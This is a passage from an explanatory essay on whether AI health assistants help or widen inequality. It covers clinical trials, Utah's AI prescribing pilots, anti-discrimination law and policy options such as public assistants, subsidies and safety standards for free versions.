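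There is more disagreement about whether an assistant improves people's decisions. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these with the models' answers in 3,500 reviews. They rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, higher on every criterion and found that these answers missed warning signs or the need for referral less often. This is good evidence that the model's written answers are useful, but doctors can also examine patients and order tests.

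The randomised trial by Bean and colleagues is less encouraging. About 1,300 British participants read medical scenarios and decided what to do, using either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and they were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting patients to mention details they have left out.

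The fifth premise has the least support. In Pew's 2026 survey, upper-income adults were about 1.7 times as likely as lower-income adults to use chatbots for health, so each lower-income user would have to gain about 1.7 times as much for the two groups to benefit equally overall. That is possible, because good advice is worth more to someone who has no doctor to ask. But the cost of care is an obvious obstacle to following the advice, and someone who can't pay for treatment may gain nothing from learning that they need it.

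### The two-tier objection

Barnhart and colleagues argue that cheap AI assistants could widen what they call the solidarity gap, the difference between the ideal of sharing the costs and benefits of health care and how unevenly people share them in practice. They foresee some patients getting care from clinicians who use AI while others get only a chatbot. An insured patient may have a doctor who catches the AI's mistakes before they cause harm, while an uninsured patient may not. They also fear that politicians will see chatbots as a solution, become complacent and delay investment in clinics, staff and insurance.

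Surveys suggest that most people use AI alongside doctors rather than in place of them. Among recent users in the survey by Raynes and Maese, 59% had used it for research before a visit and 56% after one. But 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million adults, which seems high, because West Health (2026) estimates from the same survey that 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about nine million. Some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary, in which case the advice saved those patients money.

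There is no direct evidence yet that chatbots make politicians complacent. People's reliance on chatbots could even strengthen the case for more investment. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine that interprets this reliance as a sign of failures in access to care, not just a preference for technology.

The objection that medical AI creates two-tier care is a weak reason to keep assistants away from poor people, because taking away a chatbot doesn't provide a doctor. Barnhart and colleagues accept that such tools can complement human care and don't propose a general ban, but they say people should avoid using ChatGPT Health for triage until it reaches an established level of accuracy. This recommendation relies partly on the disputed 51.6% under-triage rate. It also offers little to an uninsured person with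 stomach pain at two in the morning, who has to decide whether to go to hospital, with or without the assistant's help.

The objection is much stronger against a government or insurer that treats a chatbot as a replacement for care. If a state closed a rural clinic because residents could use an app, those residents would lose examinations, tests and treatment, none of which the app can provide.

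### Trials in poorer countries

The best-known study in a low-income setting tested a tool for clinicians, not patients. Penda Health runs low-cost primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI evaluated AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, they compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

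There was no statistically significant difference in whether patients later reported feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the study may have been unable to detect a modest benefit. The results also depended on an effort to get clinicians to use the tool. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so independent trials would be useful.

Research in Pakistan and Rwanda also focused on health workers. In a randomised trial, 58 Pakistani doctors trained to use AI worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. In Rwanda, researchers gave language models about 5,600 questions from community health workers and found that the models gave better answers than local clinicians. Each AI answer cost less than a cent, while one from a doctor or nurse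 cost several dollars. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

Tools for patients in settings with few resources often keep human staff involved. PROMPTS, a free text-message service from the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health, lets pregnant women and new mothers ask questions. A language model helps to answer them, and staff take over when a message suggests danger. Women can use the service on a basic phone without an internet connection. In China, a randomised trial with 2,069 patients tested a chatbot that took their medical histories before they saw a specialist. The chatbot shortened consultations by about 29%, which could let each specialist see more patients.

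These results support giving AI to overstretched health workers more than they support giving patients only an AI assistant. A clinician in Nairobi can reject a bad suggestion, and the clinic can treat the patient. The trials do not show what happens when someone with no clinic nearby relies only on a chatbot's advice.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can provide part of the care itself. One pilot lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. When the pilot launched in January 2026, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, far less than a typical doctor's visit costs. This could help patients who run out of blood pressure tablets because they can't afford the appointment to renew them.

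A second pilot, which began in October, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

Staged oversight limits the harm from early mistakes, but these numbers are too small to rule out rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors among n patients, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that result, r, is given by:

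(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

After 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. The uncertainty is far greater for small groups. If only ten of the first 100 patients were uninsured, the rate among uninsured patients could be as high as 26%. Utah could reduce this uncertainty by reviewing more cases from these groups before relaxing oversight. The pilots reduce the cost of getting a prescription, but not the cost of the drug itself.

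### Why affordability depends on policy

A patient who gets worse advice because of a low income usually has no discrimination claim, since most anti-discrimination laws do not cover income. These laws mainly protect traits such as race, sex and disability, which people can't easily change and which have long been grounds for exclusion. Income can change, and almost every business treats people differently according to what they can pay, so a general ban on doing so would open ordinary prices to legal challenge. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the US Supreme Court declined to give poorer people the special constitutional protection that applies to race.

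Some laws do address economic disadvantage. Quebec's human rights charter protects "social condition", and French law has banned discrimination based on economic vulnerability since 2016. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales must consider how major decisions affect socio-economic inequality. A disabled user in Great Britain might also argue indirect discrimination if a company's free version missed more emergencies than its paid one and disabled people were more likely to depend on it. None of these laws requires anyone to provide an affordable assistant.

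Governments therefore have to decide whether to pay for access, require it or leave it to companies.

| Option | Who pays | What it could improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | Taxpayers | Access, and referral to affordable care | May fall behind commercial models |
| Subsidy for users | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a levy | Internet access or use of paid versions | Doesn't pay for treatment |
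| Insurer coverage | Insurers and their members | Access, and links to covered care | Leaves out uninsured people |
| One safety standard | AI companies | Safety of free versions | Companies may restrict free access |

A public assistant makes the most sense where there is also a public health service. In its 2025 plan for the NHS in England, the UK government promised AI advice through the NHS App, which patients already use to book appointments. Such an assistant could offer a free appointment at the end of the conversation. In the United States, a public assistant would still have to refer many people to care they can't afford.

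Subsidising subscriptions looks like poor value on current evidence. A $20-a-month plan for each of the 4.8 million people in the Urban Institute's estimate would cost about $1.15 billion a year, and the model it gave them scored only 1.7 points higher than the free one on the main HealthBench test. The same money spent on internet access or clinic visits would probably help them more. Barnhart and colleagues suggest levies on companies that profit from people's health data, with the proceeds going to ordinary health services. They argue that the communities whose data helped make these products successful should share in the gains.

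Insurers can connect an assistant to doctors and tell patients what a visit will cost. But an insurer saves money when a patient stays at home, so it has a reason to favour an assistant that underestimates how urgently patients need care. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the insurer to publish the assistant's rate of missed emergencies.

Requiring every version of a product to meet the same safety standard would directly address unequal advice. The standard would set a minimum for detecting emergencies and a limit on false alarms, but companies could still charge for conveniences such as longer voice sessions or more uploads. They wouldn't have to give everyone the same model. They could, for example, send only urgent-sounding messages to a stronger model, which would cost much less than using it for every question.

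A company might respond by closing its free version or making it refuse health questions, which would protect free users from bad advice but leave them with no advice at all. A regulator could guard against this by setting the minimum at a level that good free models already reach and raising it as costs fall. Barnhart and colleagues would also judge these tools by whether they reduce unmet need, not by how much people use them. By that measure, an assistant that tells an uninsured woman to have a breast lump examined succeeds only if she gets the examination.
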